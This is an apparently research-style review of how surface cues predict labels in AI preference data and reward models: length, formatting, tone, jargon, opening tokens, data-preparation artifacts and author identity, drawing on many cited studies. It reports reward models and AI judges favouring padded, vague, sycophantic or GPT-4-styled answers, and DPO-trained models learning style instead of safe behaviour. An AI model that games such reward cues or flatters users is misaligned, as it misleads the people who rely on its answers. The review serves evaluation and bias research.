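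A skew this small is easy to miss. An earlier version of the same paper examined 500 pairs and found that the rejected replies were longer on average. With 500 pairs, chance typically moves the result by about 2.2 percentage points, so a true rate of 52.9% can easily look like 50%.

Lawyers' preferences follow length more closely. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had practicing attorneys make 1,530 comparisons between AI-written documents for 30 legal tasks, such as drafting counterarguments to a brief. The researchers prompted Claude Opus 4.6 to write at three levels of quality, and the version meant to be better was longer in 99.3% of pairs. The attorneys picked that version 66.9% of the time, so always picking the longer document would match their choices about 67% of the time.

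| Dataset | Released | Label source | Longer response preferred | Measured by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF, full test set | 2022 | Human raters | 52.9% | Kirin, 2026 |
| HH-RLHF, held-out training pairs | 2022 | Human raters | 51.8% | Kirin, 2026 |
| HH-RLHF, "rm-static" test set | 2022 | Human raters | 58% | Zhao and colleagues, 2025 |
| JudgmentBench | 2026 | Practicing attorneys | About 67% | Derived from Yang and colleagues, 2026 |

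The figures for HH-RLHF range from 52% to 58%, although the pairs all come from the same project. Part of the difference may arise because Kirin cut off long conversations at 768 tokens when measuring length in the test set. The mix of pairs may also matter. Some raters chose the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one, and a short refusal is often the least harmful reply available. When Singhal and colleagues trained a reward model on Anthropic's harmlessness data, its scores correlated with length at about −0.3, and reinforcement learning with it did not make responses longer. In a dataset that mixes both kinds of judgment, opposite length preferences can partly cancel, so the length rule can score near 50% even when both are present. For this reason, the rule is worth running separately on each type of prompt.

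Labels from reward models can show the same skew. *PIKA* (2025), which describes a synthetic dataset for training chat models, checked 5,000 prompts for which a reward model had chosen the best of five responses. The chosen responses were 7.5% longer than the rejected ones on average, and the model chose the longest response for 30.8% of prompts. That is about one and a half times the 20% expected if length were irrelevant. The paper takes its results as a sign that length is not the dominant factor, which seems right, but length still predicts the choice better than chance.

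### Reward models trained to ignore length

Developers have known about this problem for years, and several now curate their training data to remove it. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) tested how well that has worked by comparing an older reward model based on DeBERTa, a small language model, with four newer ones whose developers had tried to remove the preference for length. Three of the newer models are from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series and one is from AllenAI.

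On the benchmark RewardBench 2, the correlation between length and score was 0.61 for the older model and between 0.27 and 0.47 for the newer ones. These correlations may overstate length bias because they pool responses to many prompts. If some prompts call for long answers and those answers also happen to score highly, length and score will be correlated even if the reward model never favours the longer of two answers to the same prompt.

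A second test avoids this problem. The researchers took 512 general instructions, had a small chat model write 64 responses to each, and scored them all with the five reward models. Pooled across prompts, the correlation between length and score averaged 0.32 in absolute value. Within a prompt, it averaged only 0.10, and for the AllenAI model it was slightly negative. The within-prompt figure matters more because responses are compared only with others to the same prompt. It is also far below the 0.55 to 0.72 that Singhal and colleagues found within prompts in 2023. The two studies used different prompts and chat models, so the size of the drop is only approximate, but it is too large to dismiss.

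Some newer models have overcorrected, however. Fein and colleagues took grade-school maths problems and collected three solutions to each: a correct one (171 words on average), an incorrect one (184 words), and a padded version of the correct one (477 words). They checked how often each reward model scored the correct solution above the incorrect one.

The older model preferred the correct solution to the wrong one 49.5% of the time when the correct solution was short and 83.7% when it was padded. It apparently favored the longer solution without being able to tell which was correct. All four newer models did worse when the correct solution was padded, by between 7.5 and 25 percentage points. The AllenAI model had the largest drop, from 81.2% to 56.2%. A reader might reasonably prefer a concise correct solution to a padded one, but wordiness does not justify choosing a wrong answer over a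 correct one.

The same newer models had positive correlations with length on RewardBench 2, so the direction of a model's length bias can vary between datasets. It depends on the prompts and on what the extra words contain. This is a reason to let a length-only classifier learn the direction from training pairs instead of assuming that the longer response wins. Length is equally informative whether the longer or the shorter response wins 58% of the time.

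### Are longer answers simply better?

Zhao and colleagues set out to remove length bias, but even they concede that the ideal correlation between length and preference may not be zero. A thorough explanation with supporting evidence is usually better than a vague one, and users sometimes explicitly ask for detail. On this view, a length-only baseline scores 58% mostly because good judgment often favors the longer response.

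The best way to test this is to compare responses of similar length, or to change the length and see whether the preference changes. Singhal and colleagues took the first approach, sorting responses from before and after reinforcement learning into bins 20 tokens wide and measuring how much the average reward score improved within each bin. Only 2% of the total improvement remained on WebGPT, compared with 27% on RLCD and 53% on Stack Exchange, where answers were perhaps already too close to the maximum length to grow much.

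The WebGPT figure is uncertain because few responses from before and after training had similar lengths. With a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together, the share was 15%. The figures are also based on the reward model's scores, so they show that most of the extra reward went to longer responses, but not whether a person would have found those responses better.

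Evidence from medicine suggests that human judges can favour length where it adds little of importance. *Preferred, Not Safer* (2026) studied AI responses to clinical cases and found that the responses that won pairwise comparisons were systematically longer than those that lost, but were no better on the criteria that matter for safety. The extra text may have been useful in other ways, but a preference label is a poor guide to whether a long clinical answer is safe.

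Yang and colleagues ran the most direct experiment, on their attorneys. They took pairs that an attorney had already judged, kept the excellent document, and had the same AI model write a new version of the weaker one that reversed the length difference. If the excellent document had 1,000 words and the weaker one 700, the new version had about 1,300. The same attorneys then judged the new pairs. Over 300 comparisons, the share in which they preferred the excellent document fell from 70.3% to 43.7%.

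The researchers split this result into two parts with a simple model. It assumes that quality adds Q to the excellent document's win rate in both rounds, while length adds L in the first round and subtracts it in the second:

- First round: 50% + Q + L = 70.3%
- Second round: 50% + Q − L = 43.7%

Solving these gives 13.3 percentage points for length and 7.0 for everything else, so about two-thirds of the excellent documents' original advantage is associated with length, though the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 43% to 94%. The size of the length difference seemed to matter little. In the original comparisons, attorneys picked the better document 64% of the time when the lengths were closest and 66% when they were furthest apart.

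Even this experiment does not separate padding from substance. A model that has to write 1,300 words instead of 700 may well add useful analysis, and if so, the attorneys were right to change their minds. The maths problems don't have this difficulty because the correct answer stays the same however long the explanation is. For a legal memo, someone would have to read the extra 600 words and decide whether a client needed them.

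## Can formatting, wording or tokenization predict the preferred response?

Formatting and wording also help predict which response people and AI labellers prefer. In votes on chatbot answers, each cue is less predictive than length, and part of its apparent effect is due to length, since longer answers have room for more lists and headings. Tokenization, the way software splits text into the units a model reads, could also leave cues, but nobody seems to have measured them in a named preference dataset.

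### Bold text, lists and emojis

*From Lists to Emojis* (Zhang, Xiong et al., 2024) compared the formatting and tone of chosen and rejected responses in several datasets. One contains about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users pick the better of two anonymous models' answers to their question. Another contains GPT-4's comparisons of models' answers from the AlpacaEval benchmark. In both, the chosen responses more often had bold text, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone. GPT-4 also favoured emojis and links, but the Arena voters did not.

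Percentages like these give the accuracy of a simple rule. In the Arena votes, 18.5% of chosen responses and 15.8% of rejected ones contained an exclamation mark. A rule that picks the response with an exclamation mark when only one has it, and guesses otherwise, would be right 51.4% of the time (50% plus half the difference between the two percentages). In UltraFeedback, exclamation marks were slightly more common in rejected responses (24.0% against 22.5%), so the same rule would do slightly worse than guessing.

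A rule can be this weak overall and still reflect a strong preference in the few pairs where it applies. To measure that preference directly, Zhang and colleagues built pairs that differ only in format, matching each response that had a given pattern with a copy that had the pattern removed. GPT-4 Turbo and six open preference models then compared the two versions. The table gives the percentage of comparisons won by the version with the pattern, counting a tie as half a win. Each percentage is based on 200 pairs, so a model with no preference would score within about seven points of 50%.

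| Model | Bold | List | Emoji | Exclamation mark | Link | Affirmative tone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 89.5 | 75.8 | 86.8 | 80.5 | 87.3 | 88.8 |
| ArmoRM | 98.0 | 50.5 | 55.0 | 34.5 | 27.0 | 28.5 |
| Pairwise-model | 97.0 | 93.5 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 84.8 | 47.8 |
| FsfairX | 95.5 | 68.5 | 15.0 | 28.5 | 64.5 | 59.5 |
| Skywork-Critic | 99.3 | 88.8 | 97.3 | 77.8 | 75.0 | 85.0 |
| Zephyr (trained with DPO) | 37.5 | 50.0 | 26.5 | 72.0 | 58.0 | 21.0 |
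| OffsetBias | 77.5 | 84.0 | 28.0 | 38.0 | 62.0 | 30.5 |

Four of the six open models chose the bold version at least 95% of the time. Models had opposite preferences on other features, such as emojis, which FsfairX almost always rejected and Skywork-Critic almost always chose. OffsetBias, a version of FsfairX trained further to remove several other biases, had a weaker preference for bold text than FsfairX but a stronger preference for lists (84%, up from 68.5%).

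The training data only partly explain these preferences. Zephyr was trained on UltraFeedback, and Zhang and colleagues consider its preference for links and exclamation marks consistent with that dataset. Links were more common in UltraFeedback's chosen responses, but exclamation marks were not.

Removing a pattern can also make a response worse. A link may be useful, and a list may be hard to read without its markers, so some of these preferences could be reasonable. Bold type is the clearest case because removing it doesn't change the words.

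### Style control in Chatbot Arena

Arena's operators have tried to separate the effect of style from that of quality. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) explains the method, which extends the Bradley–Terry model. Each chatbot has a single strength, in place of the score that a reward model gives each response, and style control adds terms for differences between the two answers:

log-odds that A wins = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ₁ × length difference + γ₂ × list difference + γ₃ × header difference + γ₄ × bold difference

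The regression estimates the strengths and the four coefficients (γ) together. Each difference is relative, computed as (A − B) / (A + B), so a 20-token gap is larger between short answers than between long ones. It is 0.33 for answers of 40 and 20 tokens, but 0.02 for answers of 520 and 500 tokens. LMSYS then normalizes the differences so that the coefficients are comparable.

| Style terms included | Length | Lists | Headers | Bold |
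|---|---|---|---|---|
| All four | 0.249 | 0.031 | 0.024 | 0.019 |
| Formatting only | – | 0.111 | 0.044 | 0.056 |
| Length only | 0.267 | – | – | – |

Assuming the usual normalization by standard deviation, an answer one standard deviation longer than an equally strong rival wins 56% of the time, while an answer that leads by one standard deviation in its use of lists wins 51% of the time.

The coefficient for lists falls from 0.111 to 0.031 once the regression includes length, while the coefficient for length barely changes when formatting is added. Lists therefore seemed to predict the preferred response mostly because they correlate with length. A formatting-only baseline can likewise score above 50% by using the number of bullet points as a rough measure of length, so its score needs to be compared with that of a length-only baseline.

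With style control, GPT-4o-mini fell from 6th to 11th in the rankings and Grok-2-mini from 6th to 18th, while Claude 3 Opus rose from 16th to 10th. Some of these shifts may reflect quality, because working through a problem step by step can make an answer both longer and better, as LMSYS points out.

*Does Sentiment Matter Too?* (Chen, Chiang and colleagues, April 2025) added emojis and tone to the regression, using a language model to sort answers into five tones from very negative to very positive. The coefficient for emojis was close to zero (−0.004), which agrees with Zhang and colleagues' finding about Arena voters. The coefficients for very positive tone (0.029) and neutral tone (−0.026) were small compared with that for length (0.238).

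Tone looks more important in the raw votes. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time, but that figure isn't adjusted for which models wrote the answers or how long they were. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask a chatbot to insult them.

The site, now called Arena, still corrects its rankings by adding terms to this regression. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026) records two additions in May 2026, both for votes from conversations begun with a single model. One offsets a tendency to favour the answer on the left. The other offsets an advantage for models from the same organization as the model that wrote the earlier replies. Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* (2025) describes a competing leaderboard that controls for length, formatting and loading time, which can affect votes even though it doesn't appear in the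 text.

The same regression becomes a partial-input baseline if the tester drops the model strengths, fits the style coefficients on training pairs and measures accuracy on new pairs. Those coefficients would probably differ from Arena's, because they would also reflect any correlation between style and model strength.

### Where reward models and people disagree about wording

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied length, list structure, jargon, sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user) and vagueness. For each feature, they took 100 queries and had GPT-4o rewrite an answer to have more of it. Rewriting can change other things too, so they had GPT-4o rewrite the result again to remove the feature, then compared the two rewritten versions. Comparing two rewrites avoids some of the damage that simply deleting a pattern can do.

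Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided. Paid annotators judged the pairs for four of the features. The researchers judged the pairs for vagueness themselves because most of the queries were technical. They then compared the human choices with those of four reward models trained on the Skywork reward data, a collection of about 80,000 pairs from several sources.

People and reward models agreed about structure. The reward models chose the more structured version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. For length and jargon they were far apart:

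- The reward models chose the longer version 60.1% of the time, and people 33.7%.
- The reward models chose the version with more jargon 47.5% of the time, and people 20.9%.

With 100 pairs, chance typically moves each figure by about five points, so both gaps are too large to be due to chance. The length result helps explain why people often choose longer answers in ordinary datasets. GPT-4o was told to lengthen the answer and change nothing else, which mostly produces padding, and people rejected the longer answers two times out of three.

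The reward models chose vague answers about 61% of the time, again much more often than people did. They chose sycophantic answers about as often as people did overall, but disagreed with the human majority on about 41% of individual pairs. Some of this disagreement is noise, because the annotators often disagreed among themselves. The three AI judges in the study chose the sycophantic answer roughly 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people.

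For every pair, Bharadwaj and colleagues measured how much more of a feature one response had than the other, using a token count for length and a yes-or-no flag for lists. They then correlated that difference with the choice between the two responses, so a positive correlation means that responses with more of the feature tended to win. Averaged over the five features, the correlation was −0.12 for people and +0.36 for a reward model. The paper describes the features as nearly three times more predictive of the model's choices than of people's. That is true of the size of the correlations but understates the disagreement, because on average people mildly disliked the features that the model favored.

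The researchers also looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 pairs from the reward models' training data. When only one response had a list, the label favoured it 65.5% of the time. When only one had jargon, the label favoured it 54.4% of the time. (The paper calls these labels human, but some of the collection's sources use labels from models.)

The jargon figures are the most informative because people shown jargon by itself chose it only 21% of the time. Technical terms may often have accompanied real expertise in the training data, giving a reward model trained on those pairs little basis for separating the two. The direction of a skew in a dataset therefore doesn't reliably show whether people like the feature itself.

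*Style Outweighs Substance* (Feuer et al., 2025) found that AI judges gave style more weight than factual accuracy and safety. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2025) found that evaluators rated answers with factual errors above answers that were too short or had grammatical mistakes. If evaluators like these labelled a dataset, a baseline that detects fluent, well-developed prose could predict many of the labels without checking any facts.

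### Searching for cues automatically

All of these studies began with a list of suspected shortcuts. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) automates the search instead. GPT-4o reads batches of examples without their labels and proposes surface patterns, each written as a line of code that returns true or false. The program runs every pattern on the data and keeps those associated with a label, after correcting for the number of patterns tested. It then checks the remaining patterns on a separate part of the data. *UNMASK* applies this search to each of the six subsets of RewardBench 2.

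They report the strength of each association as an odds ratio. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it doesn't happen, and an odds ratio divides the odds when a pattern is present by the odds when it is absent. In an invented example, 80 of 100 responses with an apology are chosen, giving odds of 0.8 / 0.2 = 4, and 80 of 400 responses without one are chosen, giving odds of 0.2 / 0.8 = 0.25. The odds ratio is 4 / 0.25 = 16, although responses with an apology are only four times as likely to be chosen (80% against 20%). An odds ratio of 1 means no association.

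| Subset | Pattern in the example | Points to | Odds ratio | Share with that label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Focus | Response over 300 words | Rejected | 6.39 | 82% |
| Focus | More than three bullet points | Rejected | 6.11 | 81% |
| Focus | The phrase "In summary," | Rejected | 4.94 | 92% |
| Safety | Prompt about personal information, and a refusal phrase | Chosen | 161 | 100% |
| Safety | Apologetic words | Chosen | 25.5 | 89% |
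| Math | "Let me help you solve this step by step" | Chosen | 22.7 | 86% |
| Factuality | Section headers | Chosen | 2.83 | 47% |

The percentages in the last column need to be compared with the base rates. In most of RewardBench 2, each prompt has one chosen response and three rejected ones, so calling every response rejected would be right 75% of the time. The 82% for long responses in Focus is only a little better than that, and short length is more informative. Dividing the odds for long responses (0.82 / 0.18) by the odds ratio of 6.39 implies that about 42% of short responses were rejected, so 58% were chosen, more than twice the usual 25%. The 47% for headers in Factuality is also nearly double the usual rate.

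Length and layout are the strongest predictors in Focus, but longer and more heavily formatted responses tend to be the rejected ones, the reverse of the usual pattern in preference data. A reward model with the common bias towards long, bulleted answers would lose points on Focus, and one that simply favoured short answers would gain points.

The paper's main text attributes the odds ratio of 161 in Safety to apologetic refusals, but its full list shows that the pattern also requires a prompt about personal information, so a response-only baseline can't detect it. Such a baseline could still use apologetic words alone, which have an odds ratio of 25.5. The exact figure also means little. If every response with the pattern was chosen, the odds are 1 / 0 and the ratio is infinite. A finite value would then probably come from adding a small number to each count, which makes it depend heavily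 on the number of examples.

Refusing to reveal someone's personal information is often the right answer, so the association between refusals and preferred responses is partly legitimate. The association with particular wording is more suspicious, because a reward model could do well on Safety by rewarding "I'm sorry" wherever it appears, including in replies to harmless requests. This would show up in the benchmark only if it contained enough harmless requests. A separate set of harmless requests would help distinguish a model that rewards appropriate refusals from one that rewards the phrase.

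Ravuru and Srivastava did not test whether any reward model uses these patterns, and their experiments on MultiNLI give reason not to assume that one does. Editing out the pattern with the highest odds ratio there (about 10) had no reliable effect on either of the two models they tested, though they had only 27 usable edits. Their search also missed any pattern that could not be written as a short line of code. In the subset on following precise instructions, none of 95 candidate patterns passed, which could mean that the subset is clean or that its cues are subtler.

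### How much does the opening give away?

A response's first few sentences may be enough to predict its label. Qi, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Shallow Preference Signals*, cut both responses in every training pair down to their opening tokens. They trained two-billion-parameter reward models on the prompts and shortened responses, then measured each model's accuracy on RewardBench.

| Training data | Full responses | First 50% | First 40% | First 33% | First 25% |
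|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork | 75.85% | 75.88% | 76.35% | 70.00% | 69.92% |
| UltraFeedback | 73.91% | 73.27% | 71.94% | 70.18% | 63.55% |
| RLHFlow | 65.96% | 72.16% | 69.71% | 62.44% | 55.62% |
| Stanford Human Preferences | 70.08% | 70.56% | 69.89% | 68.82% | 67.12% |

Discarding half of every response barely worsened predictions of which response was preferred, and it improved them on the RLHFlow data. The pattern also appears in the Stanford comments, which people wrote, so it isn't limited to text from language models.

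Training on 40% of each Skywork response raised overall accuracy by half a point, but accuracy on ordinary chat fell from 80.7% to 70.4%, while accuracy on reasoning rose from 70.4% to 81.0%. The overall gain is the net result of these large changes, so it is weak evidence that shorter training text is better.

DPO gave a similar result. Qi and colleagues trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on the Skywork pairs and had GPT-4o compare its answers on AlpacaEval's 805 prompts with those of a standard baseline model, adjusting for length. Training on full responses raised the win rate from 21.5% to 24.9%. Training on only the first half of each response gave 25.2%, and the first 40% gave 24.9%, but the first quarter gave 21.1%, no better than before training. With 805 prompts, differences of a few tenths of a point are well within chance.

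Qi and colleagues conclude that the signal in preference data is concentrated in the early tokens and that training on it may align only the openings of responses. But an early signal need not be superficial. In their example, the prompt asks whether 9.11 or 9.9 is larger, and the first sentence of each response gives the answer, so a reader could judge the pair correctly from those sentences alone.

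The method also preserves the length cue. Keeping 40% of a 500-token response and a 300-token response leaves 200 and 120 tokens, so the first is still longer by the same proportion. A stricter test would hide the prompt and keep the same number of tokens from both responses, say the first 50. A classifier that still predicted the label would have to be using the wording or apparent quality of the openings, because it couldn't compare the responses' lengths or judge how well they fit the prompt.

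### Spaces, end markers and cut-off text

Some possible cues are invisible to a person reading the dataset. A reward model usually computes its score from its internal state at the last token, the only position where that state can reflect the whole response. Anything unusual about the ending is therefore located where the model computes its score.

If every response ends with the same special marker, that last token reveals nothing by itself. But data preparation can treat the two sides of a pair differently:

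- **Trailing spaces or blank lines.** If chosen and rejected responses came from different files and a script cleaned only one of them, a stray space would mark the other side.
- **Missing end markers.** A response without the marker ends in a full stop or an ordinary word, which gives the model a different final token.
- **Cut-off responses.** Models stop writing when they reach a token limit. If one side's responses came from a model with a lower limit, more of them would stop in mid-sentence.
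- **Leftover template text.** Chat data include labels that show who is speaking, and a faulty script could leave a fragment of one at the end of a response.

A cut-off answer is worse for the user, so a label that penalizes it may be correct. The same reasoning doesn't justify penalizing a trailing space, which makes no difference to the user.

Truncation during training can create another cue. Software often shortens inputs that exceed a maximum length, and if it cuts the end of a long response, it also removes the end marker. A reward model could then learn to treat a missing marker as a rough sign that the response is long.

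No published study appears to isolate the effect of these flaws in a named preference dataset. The nearest evidence is Ravuru and Srivastava's finding that, in the Ties subset of RewardBench 2, answers to questions were rejected more often if they didn't end with a full stop (odds ratio 1.71). A final character can therefore carry information about the preference, but punctuation is the writer's choice, not an error in preparing the data. Qi and colleagues trained reward models on pairs in which nearly all responses, preferred and rejected, stopped early. These models did about as well on RewardBench as models trained on complete responses, so they can't have needed cues from the original endings. Models trained with those endings might still use them.

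A direct test would compare a response-only baseline before and after cleaning the text:

1. Train the baseline on the original responses and record its accuracy on held-out pairs.
2. Clean both sides with the same code: remove trailing spaces and leftover template text, and add the same end marker to every response.
3. Train a new baseline from scratch on the cleaned text, with the same split into training and test pairs.
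4. Compare the two accuracies on the same test pairs.

If accuracy fell from 62% to 58%, about four points would have come from the flaws that the cleaning removed. Making the cleaning changes one at a time would show which flaw was responsible. With 8,000 test pairs, chance typically moves each accuracy by about 0.6 points, so the tester should be able to detect a real effect of a point or two, especially by repeating the training with several random seeds.

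Cleaning cannot restore the text missing from cut-off responses, but the tester can drop every pair that contains one. The tester should then score both baselines on the remaining pairs only. Otherwise, a change in accuracy might come from removing the longest responses.

A check that takes less compute is to train a classifier on only the last few characters of each response, including spaces and markers. If its accuracy exceeds 50%, the endings help predict which response is preferred, and inspecting the most predictive ones can show whether they are punctuation, unfinished sentences or text left behind by a script.

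## Can the model that wrote a response give the label away?

The model that wrote a response can reveal the label if most of a dataset's chosen responses come from one language model and most of the rejected ones from another. A classifier can then predict the label without the prompt by recognizing which model wrote each response, because models differ in their typical length, layout, stock phrases and many smaller habits.

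Suppose that every pair contains one response from a stronger model and one from a weaker model. Let q be the share of pairs in which the label favours the stronger model's response, and let a be how often the classifier correctly identifies that response. If the classifier always picks the response it attributes to the stronger model, and its mistakes are unrelated to the labels, then:

accuracy = a × q + (1 − a) × (1 − q)

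When *a* is 95%, accuracy is 95% if the stronger model always wins, 74% if it wins 77% of the time, and 50% if the two models win equally often.

### Orca DPO pairs

Intel's Orca DPO pairs, an open dataset of 12,859 pairs, are an extreme case. The chosen responses come from GPT-4 and the rejected ones from a LLaMA model with 13 billion parameters, according to *More is Less* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025). Nobody compared the two responses in each pair. The labels rest on the assumption that the answer from GPT-4 or GPT-3.5 Turbo is better, according to *Clean an existing preference dataset*, a tutorial from Argilla, which makes data-labelling tools. So q is 100%, and a classifier that could always recognize which model wrote a response would get every label right.

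Argilla checked the assumption by having GPT-4 Turbo rate both responses in every pair, in random order.

| GPT-4 Turbo's ratings | Pairs |
|---|---|
| Higher for the chosen response | About 6,900 |
| Equal (or missing) | About 4,000 |
| Higher for the rejected response | About 2,000 |

The ratings supported the original label in only slightly more than half of the pairs. Argilla swapped the labels of the 2,000 pairs in the last row. This lowers q from 100% to about 77% among pairs without a tie, so author identity remains a strong cue after the correction. The true figure may be lower, because the judge belongs to the same family as the model that wrote the chosen answers, and GPT-4 tends to favour its own responses.

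Argilla then recommended a filter that drops ties, pairs whose better response scored below 8, and questions that match the training set of GSM8K, a collection of grade-school maths problems. This leaves 5,922 pairs, 54% fewer than before. In a post announcing the dataset, dvilasuero (2024) reported that a chat model trained on the smaller set outperformed its baselines. The filter also removed wrong labels and poor answers, so this result doesn't show that weakening the author cue helped.

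The original labels reward GPT-4's habits even in pairs where its answer is worse. That may be acceptable to a developer who wants a small model to write like GPT-4.

### Pairing a model's answers with a stronger model's

Wang, Chen and colleagues tested how this kind of pairing affects safety. They built several preference datasets from the same 10,000 safety-related prompts and used DPO to train six chat models on each dataset. The models had seven or eight billion parameters. GPT-4o then rated 100 of each trained model's responses to harmful requests. The last column below gives the share that received the worst rating, averaged over the six models.

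| Chosen response | Rejected response | Harmful |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's | The trained model's own | 54% |
| A larger open model's | The trained model's own | 55% |
| Best from six models of similar size | Worst from the same six | 28% |
| Best from 11 models, including GPT-4o | Worst from the same 11 | 22% |
| Best of the trained model's own | Worst of the trained model's own | 14% |

The researchers also trained a linear classifier to tell chosen responses from rejected ones, which is close to a response-only baseline. It scored nearly every chosen response in the GPT-4o pairs close to 1 and nearly every rejected one close to 0, while the scores overlapped much more on pairs from a single model. DPO's loss on the GPT-4o pairs fell almost to zero within the first few training steps, which the researchers take as a sign that the models had learned to recognize style instead of safe behaviour.

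That is plausible, but the 40-point difference between the first and last rows probably overstates the effect. Nobody checked which response was safer in the first two datasets, whereas a reward model picked the best and worst responses in the other three. Among those three, mixing authors raised the share of harmful responses by 8 to 14 points, and the increase appeared in all six models.

The harm was hard to trace to any one feature. In another dataset, which paired human-preferred responses with the trained model's own, 51% of responses were harmful. The rate was 49% after matching average lengths, 53% after keeping only pairs with equally relevant responses, and 60% after removing list symbols and leftover speaker labels. The model may have used other cues to an author's style when one was removed. Style may also not have been the main problem in this dataset.

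The choice of dataset made little difference on general benchmarks such as MMLU. Those are mostly multiple-choice tests, though, and would reveal little about a change in writing style.

### What reward models memorize

Which model wrote a response can also matter when users choose freely. Verhoeven and colleagues compared PRISM, which draws on a pool of 21 models, with Community, where Llama 3.3 70B wrote every response. In PRISM, a user's first message gets up to four responses from the pool, and the winning model then supplies all the responses for the rest of the conversation. They used 57,900 pairs from PRISM and 137,000 English-language pairs from Community.

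They split each dataset by user, so every pair was in the training data for 20 of the 25 reward models and held out from the other five. A pair's memorization is the average probability its label received from the 20 models trained on it, minus the average from the other five. If those averages were 95% and 60%, its memorization would be 35 percentage points.

To find out what drives these numbers, the researchers annotated each response with 84 features, such as its length, its emotional tone and whether it refused the request. They added the datasets' own records, including who wrote each response. They trained a small neural network to predict each of the three quantities from the differences between the two responses. They then used Shapley values, a standard method, to divide each prediction among groups of features. The table gives the average size of the four largest contributions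 in PRISM.

| Group of features | Pair in training | Pair held out | Memorization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Author identity | 0.47 | 0.44 | 0.45 |
| Gap between the user's ratings | 0.35 | 0.11 | 0.25 |
| Length and complexity | 0.15 | 0.36 | 0.20 |
| Compliance, refusal and similar behaviours | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Author identity has the largest influence in every column, although the reward models never saw the authors' names and had to infer them from the text. But the ranking depends on the measure, since author identity on its own explained only 2% of the variation in memorization, while the gap in ratings on its own explained 21%. Author identity alone explained 27% of the variation on training pairs and 12% on held-out pairs.

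The reward models' ranking of the 21 authors closely matched the users' ranking. The rank correlation (Kendall's tau) was between 0.81 and 0.85, so the two rankings put more than 90% of pairs of authors in the same order. The reward models did badly on unseen response pairs in which a user had preferred the response from the usually less popular author. They did much better when such pairs were in the training data, apparently by memorizing the exceptions.

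They also did worse when the same model had written both responses. This is a serious weakness because, in reinforcement learning, every response comes from the model being trained. A reward model that relies on recognizing which model wrote a response would therefore be least useful in the training it was built for.

### A trace of the recruitment wave

Author identity can't be a cue in Community, but the way its makers recruited users left a detectable pattern in the data. The reward models did much worse on unseen pairs from users with at most a secondary education. Verhoeven and colleagues found that these users didn't differ from the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics, but about nine in ten had joined in a second recruitment wave meant to bring in more people with less education. The researchers conclude that the reward models memorized this trait through the users' prompts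 and preferences.

Since the wave and the education level cover almost the same people, the data can't show which one matters. This is also probably not a shortcut in the usual sense. When the researchers held out one user from the second wave, most of the others stayed in the training data. If the wave shared a simple pattern of preferences, the reward models should have been able to apply it to the held-out user, but they did poorly. This suggests that these users' choices were hard to predict and that the models memorized them one by one.

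### Habits that carry over to unseen pairs

Length and complexity influenced the reward models more on held-out pairs than on training pairs in both datasets. Their contribution was 0.36 on held-out pairs and 0.15 on training pairs in PRISM, and 0.20 and 0.10 in Community. Verhoeven and colleagues call this overgeneralization. The models correctly predicted unseen pairs in which the longer response won, but had to memorize pairs in which the shorter one won. In some of the most heavily memorized PRISM pairs, the chosen response was a single word.

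Compliance followed the same pattern. The reward models easily predicted the user's choice when the user preferred a response that complied over one that refused. When the user preferred the refusal, the models usually got the pair right only if it was in their training data. This could cause problems with harmful requests, where refusing is often the better response.

The study probably shows more memorization than ordinary training would produce. The researchers deliberately trained for three passes through the data, although accuracy on unseen pairs peaked after one and then fell, from 65% to 63% on PRISM and from 72% to 69% on Community. Their models also had only one billion parameters, but a smaller experiment with three-billion-parameter models gave very similar results. The feature analysis is correlational, so it can't prove that a reward model used an author's style to reach its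 score.

### How sensitive are newer reward models to style?

Fein and colleagues measured sensitivity to style without using the names of the authors. They asked whether a reward model gives higher scores to text that a particular language model would be likely to write. Their measure has three steps:

1. Calculate how probable a response is under language model m, as a log-probability per byte of text.
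2. Subtract the median of the same quantity for nine other language models. The result is high if the response is unusually typical of m.
3. Correlate this difference with the reward model's scores over many responses.

The second step is necessary because ordinary, fluent text is probable under every model. The researchers used 4,800 responses, written by 24 models to real users' prompts, and tested the same five reward models as in their work on length bias. These are some of the rank correlations:

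| Reward model | Average size, all ten styles | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 0.08 | 0.27 | 0.11 | 0.01 | −0.12 |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 0.11 | 0.25 | 0.19 | −0.21 | 0.05 |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.17 | −0.12 | −0.01 |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 0.12 | 0.37 | 0.10 | −0.12 | −0.05 |
| DeBERTa | 0.10 | 0.18 | −0.01 | 0.16 | −0.23 |

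Most of these effects are weak. The squared correlation, a rough estimate of the variation explained, is about 1% for an average style and 14% for the largest correlation, 0.37. All five reward models favoured text typical of Qwen2.5-7B. They did not simply favour the models they were built from, since the 8B Skywork model, based on Qwen3-8B, had a correlation of only 0.06 with Qwen3-8B's style.

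Some of this may reflect quality. Three of the four newer reward models gave lower scores to text typical of Llama 2, an older and weaker model, and a careful human judge might do the same. But quality can't explain all of it, because the correlations with Gemma-3-12B, a fairly capable model, were all close to zero or slightly negative. Fein and colleagues greatly reduced length bias by removing one direction from a reward model's internal activations, but they classify sensitivity to style as a bias that resists such a simple correction.

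### Do better models just write better answers?

If one model really does write better answers than another, its responses should win more often, and author identity will predict the label even when every label is right. The Elo ratings that Chatbot Arena computes from users' votes show how large this effect can be:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 + 10^(−lead / 400))

A model with a 100-point lead should win 64% of the time, and one with a 200-point lead 76%. A rule that used only the names of the two models would therefore be right in 64% or 76% of such pairs, even if every voter had judged carefully.

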